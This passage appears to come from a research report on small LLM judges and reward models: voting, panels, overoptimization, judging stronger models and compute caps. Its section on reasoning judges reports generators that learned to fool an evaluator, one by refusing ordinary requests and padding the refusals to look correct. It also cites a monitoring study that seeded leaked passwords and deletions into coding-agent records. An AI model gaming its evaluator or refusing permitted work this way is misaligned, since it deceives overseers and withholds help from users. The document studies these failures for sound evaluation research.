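Reasoning less than doubled the compute because a judge that writes only a short verdict spends about four fifths of its compute reading the question and answers. But the price would rise more, because models read many tokens at once but write them one at a time, and OpenAI charges six times as much for a token GPT-5.4 writes as for one it reads. At that ratio, reasoning would more than triple the price of a verdict.

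On harder chat, the model judged 22.5% of pairs correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it. Reasoning also increased the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, from 83% to 91%. But even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, on harder chat and safety.

Laddha and colleagues found that reasoning can also lower accuracy when the judge already has the solution. They allowed each judge either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or up to 8,192. Of the 13 models that could work both ways, eight judged mathematics better with the 10-token limit, probably because they only had to compare two final answers. The higher limit helped eight of the 13 on general reasoning. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what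 a pronoun refers to.

Long reasoning also made some judges easier to sway. Telling the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its score by 1.4 points when it gave quick verdicts and by 11.9 points when it reasoned at length.

Frontier judges seem to gain less from reasoning than cheaper models do. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested 16 models on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Apollo had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into the records, and each model rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. Reasoning improved the cheaper models' rank correlation with the reference ratings by 0.06 to 0.09. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.012, and GPT-5.5 showed no measurable gain, although reasoning cost an extra $0.10 per record.

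This comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning on frontier judges. Even with the reasoning setting off, every model had to write a detailed justification of its rating, which may have had much the same effect. A group of AI models produced the reference ratings, but those models had been told which failure was in each record, and Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand.

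### Why five votes are worth less than five judges

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70% of pairs. If it judges each pair five times and its errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five votes are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

Five votes would therefore raise accuracy from 70% to about 84%, and with enough votes it would approach 100%.

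Now suppose the errors depend on the pair. The judge is right 90% of the time on 75 of every 100 pairs. On the other 25, something such as a confident tone misleads it, and it is right only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. A majority vote of five is right on 99.1% of the first group but only 0.9% of the second, so overall accuracy is 74.6%.

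| Votes | Independent errors (%) | Errors that depend on the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 75.0 |

Voting removes the judge's occasional errors on the 75 pairs it usually gets right, but it also removes the occasional correct verdicts on the other 25, so no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 75%.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

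$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the example $\rho$ is 0.57, so five votes carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and adding more votes could never raise that above 1.75. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this figure measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

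### Repeated votes from one model

In practice, gains from repeated votes look much more like those in the right-hand column. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two judges at Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised the small judge's score on PPE from 59.8% to 61.3% and the large one's from 69.6% to 70.4%. The small judge gained most on mathematics, where its score rose from 70.0% to 76.6%.

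Those 32 votes take about as much compute as one verdict from the larger judge, which is 8 points more accurate. Both options take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP if a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 per vote or verdict, roughly the length at which these judges' reasoning settled, and if the small judge reads each pair once for all its votes.

DeepSeek's researchers improved the results of voting by training a judge for it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes its own criteria for each question, critiques the answers and scores them from 1 to 10. Its criteria can differ from run to run, so repeated runs can assess different qualities of the same answers. The researchers added up the scores from these runs and also trained a second 27-billion-parameter model to discard the weaker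 critiques.

| Runs of DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Average over four benchmarks (%) | With weaker critiques discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Part of this gain only makes up for the randomness that voting requires. A judge has to choose its words partly at random, or every run would be the same. When DeepSeek-GRM-27B always picked the most likely next word, a single run scored 69.9%. Compared with that score, 32 votes added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the second model's help.

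On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge with 32 votes matched a version built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The 32 votes took about 23 times as much compute as one verdict from the larger version. RewardBench scores had stopped tracking scores on the other benchmarks, so the match may not hold elsewhere.

Conventional reward models, such as Skywork's, cannot use this method. They give the same answer the same score every time, so a second run adds no information.

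### Averaged scores and added criteria

The largest reported gain from repeated scoring comes from a test that counted ties as errors. Lail and Markham (2026), of the evaluation company Composo AI, describe it in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 and other models scored, from 1 to 10, the four answers to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions. The researchers averaged eight scores per answer. They also added one sentence to the prompt on what mattered for that type of question, such as whether each step of a calculation was correct. The table gives costs relative to a single run of GPT-5.4.

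| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Yes | 83.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5 | 1.2 |
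| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8 | 1.3 |

Averaging eight scores per answer added 9.8 points to GPT-5.4's accuracy at five times the cost. Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties. With one whole-number score per answer, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one wrong answer, and a coin toss had settled it, one run would have scored about 82% and eight runs about 84%. Some ties must have involved other combinations, so this calculation overstates the effect of ties, but it suggests that GPT-5.4's underlying judgement improved by much less than 9.8 points. Breaking ties is still useful in reinforcement learning, because the generator can't learn which of two answers is better when their scores are equal.

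The added criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points at almost no cost. Mathematics improved most, from 61.2% to 73.2%, while accuracy at judging precise instructions did not improve. With eight scores, the same mathematics criterion lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on those questions from 89.0% to 75.3%. Developers would need gold labels to find out whether a criterion helps their judge. They would also need to know each question's type, which the benchmark's categories supplied here.

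Criteria written by the judge itself are less reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on harder chat was 76.1% without criteria, 75.9% with its own criteria and 77.8% with criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% respectively. Selecting criteria this way requires knowing the right verdict in advance, so the last figure shows what good criteria could achieve rather than what a developer would get.

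Detailed criteria seem most useful when a policy determines the right verdict. In the Qwen3 experiments, a scoring guide that defined a proper refusal raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's safety accuracy by 11 points, three times as much as reasoning did.

### Panels of different models

Using several models should help more than rerunning one if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the gold label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

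The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and Qwen3-32B alone scored 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when unanimous, the panel was wrong 9% of the time. These items are unusually ambiguous, but Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on pairs from RewardBench.

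Hossain and colleagues compared panels of small and frontier judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The five small models had 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They were general models from 2024 or earlier and had not been trained as judges.

| Panel | Average judge (%) | Majority vote (%) | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66 | 70.5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87 | 88.2 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
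| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 93.3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six frontier models and the five small ones | 78 | 91.5 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The small models' errors overlapped less, so they gained more from voting, but together they still scored far below a single frontier judge. Specialized judges such as Skywork's would start from a much higher level. On 300 pairs about safety, the frontier models' advantage disappeared. The five small models scored 69.0%, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 68.0%, and all 11 models together scored 71.3%. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

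Panels of strong small judges gain very little. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge panels from their five best models, and the best panel beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 points. Debate between judges lowered scores. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised one another's verdicts scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone, and debates between different models scored at least 3.3 points below their strongest member. Judges sometimes abandoned a correct verdict after reading a confident wrong one.

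Apollo Research reports better results from panels, probably because its judges gave ratings, which can be averaged. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate failures too severely and the Claude models too leniently, so averaging the two cancels part of each error. A majority vote between two answers has to pick one of them, so it can't balance errors this way. Averaging different models consistently beat rerunning one of them, and two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The gains were small among the best judges. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, and the best group of three reached 0.92. Apollo chose that group using the same records on which it measured the result, which slightly inflates the group's score.

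### A small judge with votes or one frontier call

A small judge can give many verdicts for the price of one from a frontier model. By Sun and colleagues' estimates for judging computer-use records, one verdict from Claude Opus 4.8 costs as much as 59 from their 9-billion-parameter judge. The gap is smaller in Apollo's prices, because its cheap judges are commercial models. Averaging Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.044 per record, compared with $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.89 for a panel of three frontier models. The companies do not publish the sizes of these cheap models, or of GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so some may have more than 30 billion parameters.

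The advantage in computation depends on how many parameters the large model uses per token. With the same 1,500 tokens read and 500 written, one verdict from DeepSeek-V3 takes about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. An 8-billion-parameter judge could cast 15 votes with that much compute. Extra votes are useful when a judge is inconsistent or often gives tied scores, but they cannot supply a legal fact that the judge never learned. If a small judge has no reference solution, it is usually better to add written reasoning before adding votes.

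Neither a cap on training FLOP nor a limit on pretraining loss would restrict the extra compute used for judging. Aguirre's proposed limit on running speed does apply to inference, but it is far too high to affect a small judge, even one that votes 32 times on every pair. A cap on the share of compute that companies devote to capabilities could matter more, since extra votes on a generator's rewards would probably count toward that share.

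Frontier judges can use the same methods, and those that exist when a cap begins could keep using them. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight scores narrowed GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini from 6.9 points to 2.3. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores. Developers who already combine several runs would therefore gain little from adding more during a cap, unless they also trained judges whose errors overlap less.

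## Where small judges fail outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks test evaluators on a fixed set of answers. In use, an evaluator also has to score answers from generators released after it was trained, generators trained to maximize its scores, and generators with more knowledge than it has. Small judges become less reliable in all three situations, and large judges do too in some of them.

### Answers from newer generators

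A judge learns to recognize mistakes from the answers in its training data, and newer generators may make different ones. Singh and colleagues measured how much accuracy judges lose as a result. They took questions with known answers from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Nine open models released between June 2024 and March 2025 answered each question 20 times. In mathematics, the four weak generators were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the five strong ones in 42% to 50%.

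The researchers then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same generator. They trained one set of judges on the weak generators' answers and another on the strong generators' answers. All of the judges learned from a teacher's written verdicts, through fine-tuning, DPO or a combination of the two. Two measures compare their consistent accuracy:

$$\text{FutureProof} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

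$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

Here $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ is the accuracy of a judge trained on weak generators' answers when it grades strong generators' answers. Suppose an old judge scores 60% on old answers and 55% on new ones, while a judge retrained on new answers scores 61% on the new ones. Then FutureProof is −5 points and RefreshAdvantage is +6 points.

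The table shows the results in mathematics. "Lost" is the fall that FutureProof measures, and "regained" is RefreshAdvantage, both in percentage points.

| Judge | Fine-tuning: lost | Fine-tuning: regained | DPO: lost | DPO: regained | Both: lost | Both: regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
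| Mistral 24B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Every judge did worse on the stronger generators' answers. Outdated training may be one reason, but a strong generator's mistakes could also be harder for any judge to spot. The "regained" columns help separate these explanations by showing how much retraining added. With DPO, alone or combined with fine-tuning, retraining added more on average than the old judge had lost, so outdated training seems to explain the whole drop. With fine-tuning alone, the old judge lost 3.0 points on average and retraining added 1.1.

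The retrained judges did about as well as the old ones on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained the old DPO judges further on new answers, Ministral 8B matched a fully retrained judge and the 24-billion-parameter model came within 0.7 points, but Llama 3.1 8B was 3.3 points behind.

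The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new generators. They graded fresh answers to questions from their training data and answers to questions outside it. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. The average difference was about 5 points, compared with 3.6 for stronger generators, and the largest judge had the biggest drops. A judge has probably memorized part of the solution to a question it trained on, which helps it grade any answer to that question. Accuracy on unseen questions is therefore the better guide to how well a judge will work in use.

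The study only roughly simulates progress over time. It treats Qwen2.5-7B as a strong, newer generator and Ministral 8B as a weak, older one, although Qwen2.5-7B came out a month earlier. Even the strong generators solved only half the problems, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of 2026. The study didn't test any judges trained by reinforcement learning on gold labels, or include a prompted frontier judge for comparison.

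Retraining is also unusually easy in mathematics, because the existing answer key can label a new generator's answers automatically. If people have to supply the labels, they must label a new set of answers for each new generation of models.

### Formats and criteria outside the training data

A small judge can also fail because its task changes. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judge models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Their makers had reported results comparable to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but this held up only on the makers' own tests.

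| Test | Small judges (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test | 82.4 (JudgeLM) | 84.2 |
| Conversations with several turns | 48.7–55.2 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary pairs from LLMBar | 53.0–70.0 | 93.5 |
| LLMBar pairs with an attractive wrong answer | 16.5–46.8 | 64.2–76.6 |
| Spotting invented facts in answers | 47.9–58.3 | 72.5 |

On the pairs with an attractive wrong answer, every small judge did worse than guessing. Accuracy also depended on format. Prometheus, trained to grade one answer at a time, chose correctly in 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs when it saw both answers together. It reached 54.2% when it graded them separately and the researchers compared the grades.

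Huang, Qu and colleagues concluded that training had turned these judges into classifiers for one task. Instructions to look only at factual accuracy or toxicity made little difference to their scores. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when prompted to explain their reasoning first. A classifier built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, nearly matching JudgeLM.

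The study's remedy was to let the small judge decide the cases in which it assigns a high probability to its verdict, and to send the rest to GPT-4. This was as accurate as using GPT-4 for everything, at half the cost.

Later small judges have overcome some of these weaknesses. The best 8-billion-parameter reward models now handle misleading style well and score higher than GPT-4o on general benchmarks. Training methods have improved too. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge of images and text trained by fine-tuning struggled to compare pairs, a format absent from its training, while a judge trained by reinforcement learning adapted. Developers can also avoid the narrowing that judge training can cause by using a small general model without such training, as Laddha and colleagues did with Phi-4.

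Specialized judges still can't replace the best general models across all tasks. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared them on four benchmarks and found that specialized judges, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently do better. Most of the specialized judges also favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested models on 534 items with custom criteria, such as whether an answer could harm a brand. Prometheus 2, a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge, gave unexpected results with every prompt except the one its developers supplied. Among the general models with up to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 7B passed the initial accuracy test. The models tested were mostly from 2024, and one person labelled all the items.

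Large judges share some of these weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for longer answers, and found that both Skywork's Llama-based reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

### Training a generator against an evaluator

A mistake that lowers an evaluator's benchmark score by only a few points can do much more harm in reinforcement learning, because the generator learns to exploit it, which results in overoptimization.

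Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. The large model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a generator against each small model and used the large model's score as the measure of real quality. Real quality first rose and later fell, following one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

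$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in real quality. The distance $d$ between the optimized generator and its starting point is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the evaluator's errors then reduce it.

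In best-of-N sampling, $d$ depends only on the number of answers sampled. It is 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers, with a gain of 1.0. If a better evaluator lowers $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 answers and the gain rises to 1.25. Past either peak, sampling more answers makes the selected answer worse, even though its score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

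Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them for longer and get better answers. Each doubling in reward model size helped by roughly the same amount. The generator's size mattered much less. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated both by about the same amount.

More training data also helps the evaluator, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

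$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises the ceiling on quality by only about 40%. It also suggests how far to optimize, since $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$. With less optimization, developers miss out on available gains, and with more they risk overoptimization.

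Another remedy is to replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ stages, each with a reward model trained on the generator's latest answers, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage. This is much like retraining a judge for newer generators, because training in effect produces a series of new generators.

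Training without a separate evaluator does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train generators directly on ranked pairs.

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might no longer hold if generators became capable enough to actively manipulate an evaluator. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do so.

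### Small judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found such manipulation. The reference model was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of its scores to train small judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The team trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference model's written reasoning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The judges' scores then served as rewards for training three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

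Every generator trained with a non-reasoning judge became overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference model fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

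Generators trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept getting higher scores from the reference model, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The table compares this outcome with how closely each judge agreed with the reference model on a fixed test, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement before use | Reference model's score late in training |
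|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with the reference model's scoring criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without a teacher | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without a teacher | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference model | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference model | 89.3 | Rises |

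Agreement with the reference model on the fixed test was a poor predictor of results in training. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had copied the reference model's reasoning agreed with that model slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet it produced the opposite result. Judges that had learned to reason in about 40 or 200 tokens gave worse results on average than those that had learned to reason in nearly 1,000.

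When the researchers read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that the generators had learned to trick the reference model into scoring poor answers highly. One generator, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused ordinary requests and added text that made the refusal look correct, and it did so consistently in the more than 100 answers they checked. The trick still worked after they rewrote the reference model's instructions to warn against it.

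The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The deceptive generator scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical questions. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the technical questions.

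The small judges that copied the reference model's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses too. When a judge had learned without that reasoning, the generator found answers that only the judge overrated, and falling scores from the reference model exposed the problem. Once a judge had copied the reasoning, both models overrated the same answers. Developers who distil a small judge from a large model should therefore not rely on that large model to check the results of training.

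Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers, updating their instructions regularly and combining several judges, though different models often make the same mistakes. They found the deception by reading the answers themselves. Having people check a small sample during training would take little work and could catch similar problems.

### Judging a model that is better than the judge

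Evaluators also have trouble measuring models that outperform them. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a score of 56%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 77%. The judge's errors shrink a 35-point difference to 21 points and make the better model look much worse than it is.

A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model gets right everything the judge would, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge will mark those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the model's score will fall as it improves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also describes an experiment with real models. It used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the ten best models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 70B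 answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the ranking still changed substantially.

Developers can correct such errors with a small number of gold labels. Suppose a judge marks 70% of 10,000 answers as correct, and people then label a random 200 of them. If the share people mark as correct in that sample is 6 percentage points higher than the judge's, the corrected estimate is 76%. The correction is less precise than the original 70% because it rests on only 200 labels rather than 10,000 verdicts.

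Dorner and colleagues proved how much work a correction of this kind can save. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of gold labels needed for a given precision falls at best to

$$n \times (1 - \rho^2)$$

where $n$ is the number needed without a judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then save at most half of the labels, however many answers it marks.

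The actual saving is usually smaller. The next table applies the formula to a test that would need 1,000 gold labels without a judge, assuming the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers.

| Evaluated model's true score | Labels needed with a judge that is 80% accurate | Labels needed with a judge that is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 649 | 196 |
| 80% | 735 | 268 |
| 95% | 903 | 552 |

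An 80% accurate judge saves about a third of the labels for a weak model but less than a tenth for a very strong one. For a model that scores 80%, raising the judge's accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts the number of labels from 735 to 268.

Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, matched the theory. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving was more than half only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly.

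The limit depends on how accurately a judge grades answers, which can differ from how well it answers questions itself. A judge may be more accurate than the model it evaluates if it has a reference solution, or if it is specialized and has plenty of training data. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a half to three quarters. The limit applies to estimating a model's average score from randomly chosen answers. It does not rule out reductions from choosing more carefully which answers to label, although Dorner and colleagues found that one such method rarely did much better.

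Other statistical methods reduce the damage from a biased judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to identify the best few items in a set with 120 comparisons by a cheap judge. Correcting for the judge's bias raised the share of top items found from 50% to 61%, and choosing the most informative comparisons as well raised it to 82%. Reaching 82% this way cost less than using a frontier judge, but only the frontier judge found all the top items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds estimates of the judge's error rates into the calculation instead of treating its verdicts as true.

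Corrections based on gold labels work best when the judge is already fairly good. According to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that is 60% accurate needs about ten times as many gold labels as one that is 90% accurate before a correction reliably helps.

### Which failures a cap would ease

A cap that slowed the release of stronger generators would keep judges useful for longer. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, judges lost accuracy because the answers had changed. Under a cap the answers would change more slowly, though developers could still improve existing models through post-training. The benefit would be greatest where people have to supply new labels, because retraining is already cheap where an answer key exists.

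A cap on training compute would do little to reduce how often small judges are given unfamiliar questions, formats and criteria, because users would keep asking new questions and developers would keep finding new uses for judges. It also wouldn't make a judge trained only to compare short answers any better at assessing a long conversation.

Overoptimization would also remain under a cap. It develops within a single training run, and Gao and colleagues found that it depends little on the generator's size. Liu, Yu and colleagues produced it in small generators using 64 Nvidia A100 chips for about 120 hours. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is less than $10^{22}$ FLOP, so MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest proposal, would have allowed the run without approval. The problem could grow if developers who cannot train larger models do more reinforcement learning against the evaluators they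 have.

Judging stronger models would get easier only if judges kept improving while generators did not. A cap would not weaken today's frontier models, which small judges already trail in areas such as law, but it would slow further improvement. Developers could use the time to collect gold labels, both to train better judges and to correct the scores of existing ones.

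## Where teachers would come from under a cap

A cap would leave today's teachers in use but could cut off the supply of better ones. How much that matters to a developer of judges depends on which teachers it can use. Anyone can download an open model, customers can query a closed one for a fee, and some frontier models are available only inside the company that trained them. In the strictest case, no better teacher would appear, and judges could improve only if developers got more out of the old teachers or found other sources of correct verdicts.

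### Open teachers

Open models are the safest source of teachers under a cap, because their developers can't take back weights that others have already downloaded.

It is also slightly out of date. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may now be longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months for Chinese developers, who make the leading open models.

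An older open model can still be a good enough teacher for a judge model. On the Chinese law test, the open Qwen3-235B from 2025 scored 5.4 points below Claude Opus 4.7 but 5.8 points above the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that a developer might want to train.

A small student may also be unable to learn everything that an open teacher could teach it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with students that learned from its outputs, using two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and an advanced science test, GPQA.

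| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of its teacher on MATH but was 22 points behind on GPQA. All four students had the same teacher, so the differences between them come from the students themselves. A better teacher might not have helped the smallest ones much. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that must solve a problem before giving a verdict probably faces the same limit.

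Whether better open teachers would keep arriving depends on how high the cap is. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so a ceiling of $10^{26}$ would allow its developer a run more than 30 times as large. The ceiling of $10^{24}$ in MIRI's draft treaty would rule out even a repeat of the original run. New open teachers would then have to come from more efficient training methods, which the treaty also restricts, or from modest post-training of old models.

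The supply of open teachers also depends on what companies choose to publish. According to Epoch AI, Baidu, a Chinese internet company, gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of moving toward closed models. Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model is closed. A developer who relies on open teachers could therefore lose access to new ones even without a cap.

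### Closed teachers and the limits of 2026

A closed model can serve as a teacher only while its owner sells access and allows this use. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A judge that supplies the rewards for training a rival chatbot might count as competing with ChatGPT, though one that tests a hospital's chatbot hardly would.

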